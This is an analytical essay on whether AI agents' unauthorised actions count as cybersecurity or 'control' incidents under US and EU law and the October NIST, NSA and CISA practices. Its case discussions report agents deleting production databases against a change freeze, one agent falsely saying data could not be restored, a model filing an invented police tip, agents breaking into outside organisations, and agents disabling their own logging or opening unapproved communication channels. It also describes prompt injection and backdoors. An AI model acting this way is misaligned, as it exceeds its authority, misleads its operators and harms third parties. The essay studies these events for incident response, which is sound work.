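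The majority's approach resembles the access reading. Under it, an agent that opens a folder its account can open has stayed within its access, whatever its task was. Thomas's valet example is closer to the case of the purchasing agent, which had access to the buyer's account for one purpose and used it for another.

But *Van Buren* does not decide what "without lawful authority" means. The Court was interpreting a different phrase, "exceeds authorized access", which has its own definition in the hacking law, and much of the opinion interprets the word "so" in that definition. The majority also worried that the government's reading would make criminals of employees who read the news or send personal email on a work computer. A broad reading of the statutory definition of an incident has much milder consequences, because it gives a security team more to investigate but doesn't make anyone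 a criminal. The Court also expressly left open whether limits on access have to be technical or can also come from a contract or policy, which is the main question for an agent limited only by a sentence in its instructions.

The hacking law has a separate offence of intentionally causing damage to a computer "without authorization". In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld an IT employee's conviction for this offence. He had deleted his employer's backups and other files before leaving his job, and he argued that he had authority to do so because his work included deleting files. The court disagreed, because his permission for routine deletions did not cover these. The ruling comes close to the act reading, but the employee had acted on purpose, and a court might treat an accident differently.

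### The SEC on accidents

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates companies listed on US stock exchanges. Its 2023 rules on cybersecurity disclosure define an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. The SEC stated in an accompanying document that an accidental occurrence is unauthorised, so an accident can be a cybersecurity incident even if nobody finds any malicious activity.

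This favours the act reading. If a clerk publishes a customer list by mistake, the clerk's valid account does not excuse the company in the SEC's view. In-Q-Tel also lists "unauthorized decisions" among the unintentional failures of AI systems.

The SEC's statement is a limited guide to the jeopardy test. It explains the SEC's own rules, which use the word "unauthorized" rather than "without lawful authority", and it does not bind a court interpreting a different law. The SEC's example is also easier to classify than an agent deleting its own operator's records. In the example, a company accidentally exposes customer data, and outsiders who clearly have no right to the data gain access to it. The agent's deletion gives no outsider access.

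It is also unclear what counts as an accident when an agent acts. A clerk who deletes a folder by mistyping its name did not mean to delete it. An agent's command to delete a database is not a typing slip, and it often follows several steps that led up to it. The deletion is accidental only from the operator's point of view. That is probably the point of view that matters, because the operator grants or withholds authority, but the SEC had no reason to consider this in 2023.

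### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

In July 2025, an AI agent run by Replit deleted a customer's live production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Replit lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been documenting his experiment with the agent on X. According to his posts, he had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to do nothing without his approval.

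Lemkin also posted the agent's explanations, in which it said it had "panicked" and that the data could not be restored. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. The Mitiga executive's advice to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence, applies here.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which he called unacceptable and said "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. These are mostly changes to the agent's technical permissions, which had allowed it to do what Lemkin's instruction prohibited.

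The deletion made the data unavailable, which counts under the jeopardy test even though the data was later recovered. The agent had authority on the access reading because its database connection allowed deletions. It had none on the act reading, and the argument for this is unusually strong because Lemkin had expressly withheld approval. It is less certain that the deletion meets the policy test, because Lemkin's freeze on changes was an instruction in a chat, whereas a large company's may be a written security procedure.

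The October definition raises a different problem, which is who counts as the operator. Replit ran the agent, while Lemkin set its task and declared the freeze. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for developers that both run an agent and set its tasks and limits. If Lemkin was the operator, the agent compromised an explicit limit and the event was very probably a control incident. If only Replit was, an investigator would have to determine whether Replit had adopted its customers' instructions as limits of its own. Presumably it had, since customers pay for an agent that follows their instructions.

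A similar deletion occurred in May 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent found mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. PocketOS's chief executive claimed the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

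Authority is harder to judge in the PocketOS case than in Lemkin's. On the access reading, a company that gives an agent blanket permission to delete things has authorised it to delete everything. The act reading avoids this odd result by making authority depend on what the permission was for. PocketOS presumably meant to spare its staff from confirming the removal of temporary files and the like, and nobody there would have agreed to lose the backups.

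### Five cases under four tests

The table below applies four tests to five invented cases. In each case, the operator has given the agent a task and a valid account, no adversary is involved, and the operator has no written security rule on the subject unless the table mentions one. NIS2 binds only certain organisations in the European Union, but the NIS2 answers depend only on its definition of an incident. All the answers are interpretations of the tests' wording.

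| What the agent does | Jeopardy test | Policy test | NIS2, Article 6 | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a production database that it could write to | Yes on the act reading, because the data are unavailable and nobody approved the deletion; no on the access reading | Only if a written rule covers it, such as one requiring approval for changes to live data | Yes, because the data are no longer available and authority does not matter | Very probably, because the deletion is significant and outside the task |
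| Messages an outsider unasked | No, unless the message reveals confidential information or disrupts a system | Only if a security rule or a law restricts such messages | No, with the same exceptions | Yes, if significant; the agencies give unauthorised communications as an example |
| Makes an unapproved purchase | Probably not, because the order and the accounts are accurate and money is not information | Only if a security rule requires approval; an ordinary purchasing rule may not count | No, because data and services work normally | Yes, if significant; the agencies give unauthorised transactions as an example |
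| Turns off its own logging | Arguable, because the logging system stops working but no existing record is lost | Yes, if the operator's security rules require logging and apply to software | Arguable, depending on whether logging is a "service" | Yes, if significant, because people can no longer oversee the agent properly |
| Reads files that it could open but did not need | No on the access reading; arguable on the act reading | Only if a rule limits access to what the work requires | Probably not, unless the information reaches someone with no right to it | Only if the operator had limited the agent to other files, and only if the reading is significant |

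NIS2 covers the deletion most clearly because its definition does not refer to authority. For the same reason, it provides little basis for treating an unauthorised message or purchase as an incident when every system keeps working normally.

Whether an agent causes an incident by turning off its own logging depends on what was lost. The US statute defines availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information", and the missing records never existed as information. But the logging software has stopped working, and it is arguably an information system or part of one. The October practices address logging more directly. Under them, according to the National Law Review, operators should make sure that agents cannot access or interfere with monitoring processes and logs, so an agent that turns off its own logging has defeated a recommended control.

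Of all the cases in the table, reading unneeded files is the one where classification as an incident depends most on authority, because nothing else about it is unusual. The files are intact and unmoved, and the account could open them. The statute describes confidentiality as preserving "authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". If the operator never restricted the agent to particular folders, it is hard to name a restriction that failed, although an instruction to use only the invoices may count as one.

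Van Buren's search is a human example of this situation. The Supreme Court held that the search was not a crime under the hacking law, but his department forbade searches for private purposes, so it could easily be a cybersecurity incident under the policy test. Conduct can therefore be an incident without being unauthorised access in the criminal sense.

Unlike a curious employee, an agent usually passes whatever it reads to a language model, which for many companies runs on another firm's computers. A salary list that an agent opens unnecessarily may therefore leave the company within seconds. If the company never agreed to send salary data to that firm, this puts confidentiality at risk even if no person looks at the list. The October practice of limiting agents to the information they need would prevent this. But if the operator doesn't follow it, the operator has made the mistake, and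 it would be odd to say that the agent broke a limit nobody had set.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic described the event in a report on 9 October, just after the police issued their own statement.

According to the passages quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of these pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the model filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information about the case and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal, the page contained no description of a suspect, and the model left the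 optional name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive". The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

The tip went to spam and did not reach investigators. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, and that they then found it in the website's records. They found no sign of "unauthorized access to police systems or a compromise of department data", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

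The model had technical permission to use the form, which exists so that the public can send tips to the police and required no login or identity check. When the site opened, a deputy commissioner promised that tips could be "100% anonymous", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police launch website to help find suspects in unsolved murders* (2019).

The form let people submit more than the police had agreed to receive. The police had invited people to send information about murders, and nothing suggests that they would have accepted invented information from a test. Search Engine Journal reports that their statement called it a serious matter that an AI system had presented made-up information as coming from someone who knew about a killing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* quotes a further demand that Anthropic prevent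 similar incidents from affecting city systems "without the city's knowledge". The police therefore said both that nobody had gained unauthorised access and that Anthropic's system should not have submitted the tip. These statements are consistent if authority to use a form differs from authority to put false evidence in it.

The jeopardy test probably excludes the tip. It altered no existing record, and the database correctly stored what someone had sent. Tip lines regularly receive unreliable claims, so their staff check them. If every false statement in an online form jeopardised integrity, a fake restaurant review would also count as a cybersecurity incident. The argument for including the tip is that the US statute's definition of integrity covers authenticity, and the tip falsely appeared to come from a possible witness. That argument is slightly easier to make under NIS2, which lists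 authenticity separately.

The policy test includes violations of law. Pennsylvania's law on false reports, section 4906 of its criminal code, punishes a person who pretends to give the police information about an offence while knowing that he has none. A human who sent the same text would risk prosecution. But nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so a prosecutor would have trouble finding anyone who had committed the offence, and it is doubtful that a violation of law occurred. Anthropic's own security policies might have covered the submission, but the task instructions did not clearly do so.

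Whether the tip was a control incident is also debatable. Anthropic had asked the model to invent tasks and carry them out, so it had arguably instructed this action in a general way. Search Engine Journal reports the company's view that the model seemed to be creating example content, not trying to deceive anyone, and that this view might change with further analysis. But nobody told the model to contact the police or make up a sighting. Even if the action was uninstructed, an investigator still has to find a limit that it compromised. "Anything destructive" might cover a false tip in a murder case, but the phrase more naturally suggests deleting or damaging something.

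In a separate evaluation described in the same report, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted it several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. That broke an explicit limit, even though it looks like a simple misunderstanding. The tip to the police was arguably more troubling, but it is harder to fit under the October definition, and its best chance of qualifying rests on the word "implicit".

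### Policies that nobody wrote down

The October definition covers actions that compromise "explicit or implicit policies". It needs to include implicit policies because explicit rules can miss actions that people would forbid. For example, the model found an action that Anthropic's five prohibitions didn't cover but that almost anyone would have forbidden if asked.

Employers also rely on unwritten limits. A company that hires a temp to test websites does not need a rule against sending false evidence to the police, and if the temp did so, nobody would accept the excuse that the handbook didn't forbid it. When implicit limits count, an operator can't deny that a deletion or an unwanted payment was an incident merely because its instructions were vague.

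But an implicit policy isn't written down, so someone has to state it after the event, usually the operator, which has an interest in the answer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups some of the events under "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The Philadelphia tip presumably belongs in this group. But no instruction prohibited forms when the model sent the tip, so "should not have" refers to a limit that the company put into words only later. Hardly anyone would dispute this limit, but less obvious ones would be easy to dispute.

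An operator could misuse this freedom in two ways. It could deny that a limit existed to avoid recording a control incident. Or it could claim a limit it had never considered, so that an event caused by careless instructions looks like an agent's departure from clear ones. Anthropic did not do the second, as it acknowledged that its instructions had been imprecise, according to Volný's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii*, a Czech news article. Another company might not admit this, and outsiders would have little evidence to challenge it.

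Defenders of the wording can answer that the agencies don't expect operators to rely on unwritten limits most of the time. The practices include defining each agent's security boundaries and scope of actions as part of preparing to detect unexpected activity. An operator that does this has a document from before the event and needs the word "implicit" only for limits left out of the document. Critics can reply that the document helps least when it is vague, because the operator must then rely more on implicit limits. The practices are also voluntary, and an operator can apply the definition without following them.

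Other evidence could reduce the guesswork. If a company requires its employees to get approval before contacting a public authority, it is reasonable to infer the same limit for its agents. It would also count if staff had previously corrected an agent for similar conduct. Common industry practice might count too, although it is a weaker guide to what one operator intended. Volný notes that Google's approach to browser agents requires a user to confirm before an agent sends a message or form, which suggests that at least one large developer saw unapproved submissions as a risk.

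An investigator could then ask whether the operator would have refused if someone had proposed the action the day before. The operator clearly would have refused the false tip and the deletion of PocketOS's backups. The answer is much less clear when an agent reads an unneeded folder or sends a supplier a polite question, because a busy manager might well have said yes. In those cases the operator's later statement may be the only evidence that a limit existed, and the October definition does not require more.

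## Whether the cause of an agent's action should decide the category

Suppose a stranger had hidden an instruction to buy four hundred office chairs in a product review, and the purchasing agent had followed it. The operator would face the same bill as before, and the supplier would have to take back the same chairs. But under the October definition, the purchase would no longer be a control incident, because an adversary directed it. Specialists disagree about whether the reason for an agent's action should decide how the incident is classified, especially since the reason may not be known for days or weeks.

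### What "uninstructed" means

NIST, NSA and CISA define "uninstructed" by whether a direction came from the operator or an adversary, not by what the agent was trying to achieve. An investigator who finds a hidden instruction to buy something in a product review can classify the agent's purchase without knowing anything else about why the model responded as it did.

According to the National Law Review, the agencies treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, as they do with prompt injection. A backdoored model has been secretly trained to behave differently when it meets a trigger, such as a phrase. The saboteur may have done this months before the incident and sent no instruction on the day. A direction can therefore reach an agent through its training as well as through text.

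That raises the question of whether a developer's own training counts as a direction. Developers train agents partly by rewarding successful results, and an agent rewarded for getting round obstacles may later get round its operator's limits too. If such a reward counted as a direction, hardly any action by a developer's own agents would be uninstructed, since a model's behaviour always comes from its training in some way. The word "intentionally" could exclude these rewards, because a saboteur who installs a backdoor wants the behaviour that follows, while a developer whose rewards happen to encourage trespassing does not.

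Some events contain both kinds of action. An adversary might use planted text to tell an email agent to forward one invoice, and the agent might forward it and then delete the sent message without being told to. Because the definition applies to actions, the deletion could be a control incident even though the forwarding resulted from an attack. An investigator would have to establish exactly what the adversary had asked for.

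### Why the remedies differ

The main reason to exclude attacks is that they need different repairs. After finding the hidden instruction in the review, the operator would block the page, check which other agents had read it, and improve the filter on incoming text. The police might look for whoever wrote it. If the agent bought the chairs without any such instruction, there is no page to block and no attacker to find, and the agent may well do something similar on its next similar task. The developer has to examine the agent's training, the wording of the task and the limits that failed.

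Eurasia Review argues this cautiously, saying that different causes "may require different investigations" even when the visible result looks the same. Several of the agencies' recommended practices, as the National Law Review summarises them, suit an uninstructed action better than an attack. The agencies advise developers to preserve the model's weights and checkpoints (copies saved during training), pause similar agents during the investigation, and confirm before restarting that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

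Separate categories also make figures easier to interpret. If hijacked agents counted as control incidents, a rise in the total could mean that agents had become less reliable, or only that attackers had become more active.

But the remedies overlap more than this argument suggests. An account that could not place orders, or a rule that a person must approve them, would have prevented both purchases. NIST, NSA and CISA write in their introduction that the practices are for incidents in which AI systems "do not act as intended or authorized", which also describes the hijacked purchasing agent. The Mitiga executive who wrote for TechRadar lists the exclusion first among the document's blind spots. He is thinking of potential victims. A company whose systems an agent has entered needs the same warning and evidence whether or not a third party sent the agent there.

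### The objection that nobody knows the cause at first

BleepingComputer, a security news site, published an analysis of the October practices, sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust. According to the summary in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, a BeyondTrust expert argues in the analysis that the exclusion is hard to apply because an agent's intention is usually unknown when the incident happens. The investigator does have an identity, its permissions and a record of actions. The expert would therefore ask first whose credentials the agent used, and later why it acted. He adds that in an account log, a hijacked or misled agent looks like a compromised service account that acts faster.

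BeyondTrust sponsored the article that advises investigators to start with identities and permissions, and it has a commercial interest in that advice. In June 2026 it launched a product that checks what AI agents may do before they act and keeps a record of "who did what, when, and with what authority", according to BeyondTrust's *The Most Powerful Actor on the Endpoint Is No Longer Human* (2026).

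The article's main example is still persuasive. OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that someone had exposed their access keys to outside AI providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It said 1.4% of users were affected. Some users reported unauthorised charges, in one case $1,700 in one night. A customer who wakes up to such a bill can't tell whether a thief used the key or the customer's own agent ran all night. Either way, the right first step is to cancel the key, which only the account holder can do, through the provider that issued it.

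The volume of activity adds to the difficulty. BeyondTrust research cited in the article found that coding agents sought to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests. That is nearly ten commands per request, so knowing what a person asked for does not explain any one command.

However, the objection confuses intention with instruction. The October definition requires investigators to find out whether anyone directed the action, not what the agent intended, which may not even be a meaningful question for software. An operator that has kept everything the agent read can search it for planted instructions.

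A better form of the objection is that one finding is harder to reach than the other. One line of planted text can be enough to show that an adversary directed the agent. To show that an action was uninstructed, investigators have to rule out every such line, including text on a web page that has since changed or in notes the agent saved weeks earlier. They also have to rule out a backdoor, whose trigger might look like an ordinary phrase.

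Choosing a cause too early can also affect who hears about an event. A comment in Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem* claims that OpenAI first classified one incident as misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what the developer wanted) rather than as a security incident. The agents had gone outside their intended scope and set up a lasting, unapproved communication channel. According to the comment, that classification is why the incident became known only when researchers published their findings. The comment argues for tighter control of agents' access and cites a security vendor's research, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI decided or why. But any company that runs agents could be tempted to classify an incident this way, because a research problem sounds less urgent than a security incident.

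### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had attacked its systems. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and had meant to keep them off the internet. According to the security company GitGuardian, the intrusion reached Hugging Face's internal infrastructure and exposed credentials for internal services. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

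OpenAI had asked the agents to attempt a cybersecurity exercise, but it almost certainly did not instruct them to enter an outside company, because it was trying to keep them offline. Their isolation was a control that defined the scope of their task, and the intrusion was clearly significant. Under the definition the agencies published three months later, the intrusion was a control incident for OpenAI and an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

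Lebanon24 reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it. That explains the action, but it does not mean the agent was instructed to take it, unless an accidental reward counts as a direction.

Published explanations of the agents' goal differ. Lebanon24, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reported that they wanted the solutions to problems they had failed to solve. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. The category is the same under the October definition in either case, which is an advantage of asking about directions instead of motives.

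METR also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged messages. One agent may have acted because another asked it to. That action would still be uninstructed, because the other agent was neither the operator nor, in any ordinary sense, an adversary. But if an outsider's planted text had misled one agent, which then recruited the rest, investigators would have to decide whether all 700 had followed an adversary's instruction or only the first.

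Hugging Face could not have answered any of these questions when it found the intrusion. It did not know who the attacker was, and it had to treat the event as an attack. Even working out what had happened was hard. GitGuardian reports that investigators had to separate decoys from real damage, and that Hugging Face used its own AI agent to analyse the record of actions and reconstruct the timeline. If its response had depended on whether somebody had instructed the intruder, Hugging Face would have had no basis for choosing one until OpenAI identified the agents.

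### Anthropic's tests on real organisations

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organisations in evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) also reports that harmful software from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation, but some of the test machines were connected to the internet. The Mitiga executive writes that Anthropic mainly blamed the harness and operational failures.

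These actions can be called instructed because Anthropic told the models to attack computers and told them that no real system was within reach. A demolition crew that knocks down the house at the address on its work order has followed its instructions, even if the client wrote down the wrong address. On this view, the models did not depart from their task, so there was no control incident. Anthropic made a serious mistake in setting up its tests, and the three organisations suffered cybersecurity incidents, but retraining the models to respect their limits would not fix a wrongly connected machine.

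The argument for the opposite answer is that Anthropic directed the models to attack simulated targets, and nobody directed them to breach a real organisation. Permission to attack simulated targets does not extend to real ones, even if the models had been told that no real targets were reachable. The agencies' examples partly support this reading. According to the National Law Review, they count exploiting "a weakness introduced by human error" as a control incident, and a test machine that someone connected to the internet by mistake is arguably such a weakness. The agencies also advise operators to design controls on the expectation that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, so it would be strange if a misconfiguration excluded the event from the category.

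Neither answer fits every version of the facts. One way to choose is to imagine that the simulation had been genuine. If a model attacked only the target the exercise assigned to it, it would have stayed within its task, and the error was Anthropic's. If it went on to systems outside the exercise, it would have exceeded its task even in a genuine one, and the action was uninstructed.

A harder case is one in which a model attacking its assigned target finds clear signs that the target is real. A demolition crew that found a family in the building would be expected to stop, whatever the work order said. An operator presumably has an implicit policy that agents should do the same, but the models' instructions included a false assurance suggesting that they could continue. Whether the action was uninstructed would then depend on how strong the signs were and how much weight the models should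 have given to their operator's assurance.

The first answer seems better for a model that attacked its assigned target and had no good reason to doubt what Anthropic had told it. But an operator could then exclude one of the most serious kinds of event, an AI agent breaking into a stranger's systems, from the control incident category by showing that the operator's own instructions were wrong. Organisations that share information about control incidents would still need to hear about the break-in, because another developer might be about to make the same mistake.

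### Finding the cause afterwards

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows methods from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes running from an organisation's habits to one person's mistake. The paper proposes three kinds of causal factor for incidents involving agents.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever it works. They include its training data and training methods, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors belong to a particular job, such as an unclear task, a tool with more access than the work requires, or a web page with planted text. Cognitive errors are failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. They are closest to the incident, but Ezell and colleagues trace them back to system and contextual factors.

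Most incidents involve more than one factor. When planted text leads an agent to send private data to a stranger, the text is a contextual factor and weak filtering of incoming text is a system factor. In Anthropic's tests, the internet connection and the assurance that the machines were offline were contextual factors. If a model misread evidence that its target was real, that was a cognitive error, and its training may have made the error more likely. The October definition depends only on whether someone directed the action, which identifies just one factor. It also does not separate the agent's failures from the operator's, because an uninstructed action may result mainly from poorly written instructions.

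Ezell and colleagues also list the evidence that could confirm each factor. Investigators need logs of what the agent did, documents about the system, access to the system itself, and information about its tools. The reasoning that many models write before they act can be especially useful. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote that it planned to cheat by skipping tests. But they also cite research in which penalising a model for such reasoning led it to hide the behaviour, so innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that an agent behaved well.

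More evidence doesn't always establish the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. The company had all the training records, yet it could say only that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, "may have played a part" together. Ezell and colleagues accept that the science of identifying such causes is at an early stage, and they present their framework as a source of hypotheses for investigators to examine.

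Pustozerova and colleagues worked out what a report on an agent security incident should contain, drawing on 23 experts from universities and companies. Several of their proposed fields would help to establish who directed an action:

- what the agent read from its memory and wrote to it, which could reveal an instruction that someone planted weeks before
- how users and agents passed tasks to one another, which could show where an order entered the chain
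- message histories, records of the tools the agent used and the systems connected to it
- how independently the agent was acting, and how independently it could have acted.

They add the first two partly because Ezell and colleagues did not focus on attacks. EU law requires some logging, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that it does not specify fields for memory, tool requests or delegation. Even complete logs can be hard to combine, because agents may run in parallel on machines whose clocks are not synchronised. An investigator may then be unable to tell whether an agent read a message before or after it acted, and so whether the message could have caused the action.

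Their distinction between safety, which protects outsiders from an AI system, and security, which protects the system from attackers, resembles the October exclusion. They add that security reports need more information about the attacker. They say an AI caused the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, which places them outside their focus on attacks. For Hugging Face, however, one of these incidents was an ordinary security matter. The distinction depends on whose system the investigator is trying to protect, so two organisations could reasonably classify the same event differently.

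Pustozerova and colleagues think their description of the agent could also be used for safety incidents. This suggests that one set of records would be enough for both security and safety incidents, at least until the cause is clear. Each expert contributed to their list only on familiar subjects and did not necessarily endorse the rest, so the list is not a consensus. They also warn that a detailed report can leak private data and that attackers may target the systems that store the reports.

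### What the Agent Incident Registry can and cannot show

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to count incidents by cause. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, company disclosures, research papers, court records and the press, for events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They found 602 candidates and had 487 records after merging duplicates. Each record has a source they could retrieve and a supporting quotation.

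The registry assigns every record one of four causal roles. It separately notes whether a real person or organisation suffered a consequence, so that a successful demonstration by researchers does not count as harm.

| Causal role | What it covers | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | The system took the consequential step without a human choice in between | 380 | 124 |
| AI as target | Someone exposed or attacked the AI system | 69 | 29 |
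| Human acted on output | A person relied on what the system produced | 36 | 31 |
| Elicitation only | The source shows only that someone drew out a response | 2 | 0 |

The agent acted in 380 of the 487 records, or 78%. This role covers every case in which the agent took the consequential step, whatever the cause, so 78% is not the share of incidents in which agents misbehaved by themselves. The role applies both to an agent that forwards invoices because of planted text and to one that deletes a database unprompted.

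Another part of the coding comes closer to the October test. Kumar and colleagues call an event a "safety failure" if no adversary triggered it, and only 82 of the 380 records fit that description. The other 298 came to light as attacks, reported vulnerabilities or research demonstrations. Of the 82 safety failures, 77 caused real harm. That share is probably high because harmful events such as a deleted database make news, while misbehaviour that does no damage usually goes unnoticed.

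The registry also cannot show how common any cause is, because companies that disclose more appear more often, one research website supplies the largest block of records, and nobody knows how many times agents ran without incident. Kumar and colleagues state that their counts are not failure rates.

The sources also contain too little about authority to support an analysis of it in the registry, and they never establish exactly which tools an agent could use. Nobody can therefore tell how many of the 82 safety failures broke a limit the operator had set, and some may have been plain errors within the task. The number of control incidents in the registry is unknown, even for the events without an adversary.

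One person made or settled the first set of labels, and a second checked every record while able to see them, so there is no independent measure of how often two people would agree. Kumar and colleagues marked the causal role as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter of the total. A quotation proves that a source made a claim, but the claim may be wrong, and a company describing its own incident has reasons to prefer some causes to others. Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

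Even with these limits, recording the cause can help developers find gaps in their testing. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a test with 1,054 cases of prompt injection. Every case depends on an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database unprompted. A developer that recorded only effects might not notice this gap.

### Classifying by effect first

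Alternatively, the response team could classify an event by its effect when it happens and add the cause later. On the first day, the team would record which systems the agent reached, which account it used, who was affected and which limits it appears to have crossed. The cause would be a separate entry, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Investigators could later conclude that some events were control incidents, but the team would not need that conclusion to start responding.

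People who protect industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery, have long argued about a similar problem. Industrial Cyber's *ISA’s MLM 38A document focuses on control system cyber incidents* describes cases in which the cyber response started late because nobody recognised the failure as a cyber incident. In one, the Stuxnet attack damaged centrifuges through excess pressure while the control room received different readings, so the damage was visible long before its cause. A team that investigates every such unexplained failure as a possible cyber incident does not have to identify an attacker first.

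The same approach covers accidents. Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* criticises people in insurance and medical devices who assume that an unintentional incident was not "actually" a cyber incident. It mentions a 2008 power failure in Florida that followed an operator's unexplained actions and affected about three million people. In-Q-Tel's single "AI incident" label also covers both intentional and unintentional incidents.

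Classifying incidents by effect most clearly helps affected third parties. On 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its agents, Hugging Face could describe what the intruder had reached. Anthropic and the three breached organisations could agree on what happened without first agreeing whether the models had followed instructions.

The approach also has drawbacks. Once the team has restored the data and customers have stopped complaining, it may never replace an "unknown" in the cause column, because the investigation is expensive and nothing seems to depend on the result. Under the October category, an operator at least has to ask who directed the action. A team that sorts events by effect may also never look at actions with almost no visible effect, such as an agent reading a folder outside its task.

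Even the initial response depends partly on the cause. If planted text hijacked an agent, every agent that can read the same text is at risk. If the agent misbehaved on its own, agents that share its model or training are at risk. A team that doesn't know the cause may have to restrict both groups, which would cause some disruption.

Restricting a few extra agents for a day usually does less harm than leaving harmful ones running, and the team can lift the restriction as the evidence comes in. The team should therefore use the effect of an agent's action to decide whether and how quickly to respond. Its cause should determine what the developer repairs and how others count the event.

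If NIST's planned revision of SP 800-61 includes a Part B on misuse and malfunction, it would need to begin with the same steps as Part A, on cybersecurity incidents, because a responder who finds an agent's account copying files at night won't know which part to use.

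## How serious an event must be, and who must be told

A response team can start work before it knows why an agent acted, but it must eventually decide whether to tell anyone outside the organisation. Reporting laws apply only to some organisations and some incidents, usually the more serious ones. The order for four hundred chairs could therefore be a control incident that the purchasing agent's operator has no legal duty to report.

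### Incidents that no law requires anyone to report

Suppose a federal agency and a private company both forbid software accounts to create other accounts, and an AI agent at each creates one. If the rule is part of a written security policy, both have an incident under the policy test. The agency probably has to report it, because existing federal rules require civilian agencies to report cyber incidents, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). CISA only encourages other organisations to report, so the company can delete the account without telling anyone, unless a contract or another law requires it to.

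The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is meant to extend a federal reporting duty to many private companies, but its definition of an incident is narrower. In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), CISA explains that Congress borrowed the definition from the Homeland Security Act, which has a jeopardy test, including the words "without lawful authority", but no policy test. Congress also removed imminent jeopardy from the definition. CIRCIA therefore does not cover an agent that breaks its operator's rules without endangering a system or its information, or an agent that comes close to endangering them but does not.

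### The four thresholds in the CIRCIA rule

Under the proposed rule, an organisation has to report a "substantial" cyber incident, which is one that leads to at least one of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems or network
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business, run industrial operations or deliver goods and services
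- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider, or a compromised supply chain.

CISA wrote that whether a loss is "substantial" would depend on its type, volume, impact and duration, and it set no numerical threshold. A CISA fact sheet (2024) gives examples. An attack that keeps customers out of a service for an extended period would probably qualify. A brief failure of a public website that provides no critical service probably would not, nor would the short-term loss of a business system.

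None of the first three thresholds requires malice, and under the proposal they apply "regardless of cause". In the U.S. Code, this part of CIRCIA mentions a "malicious cyber actor" only among the factors for deciding which kinds of organisation the law should cover.

The duty to report depends more on whether somebody acted without lawful authority than on whether they meant harm. An organisation has 72 hours to report from the moment it "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred. Many companies and associations had asked CISA to start the clock only after they had confirmed the incident, but CISA refused to let them wait for proof that somebody had acted without lawful authority, because late reports would do little to warn others. An organisation that is unsure of the cause must therefore report if it reasonably believes that lawful authority may have been missing. If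 it is certain of the cause, it has to report only if lawful authority was missing.

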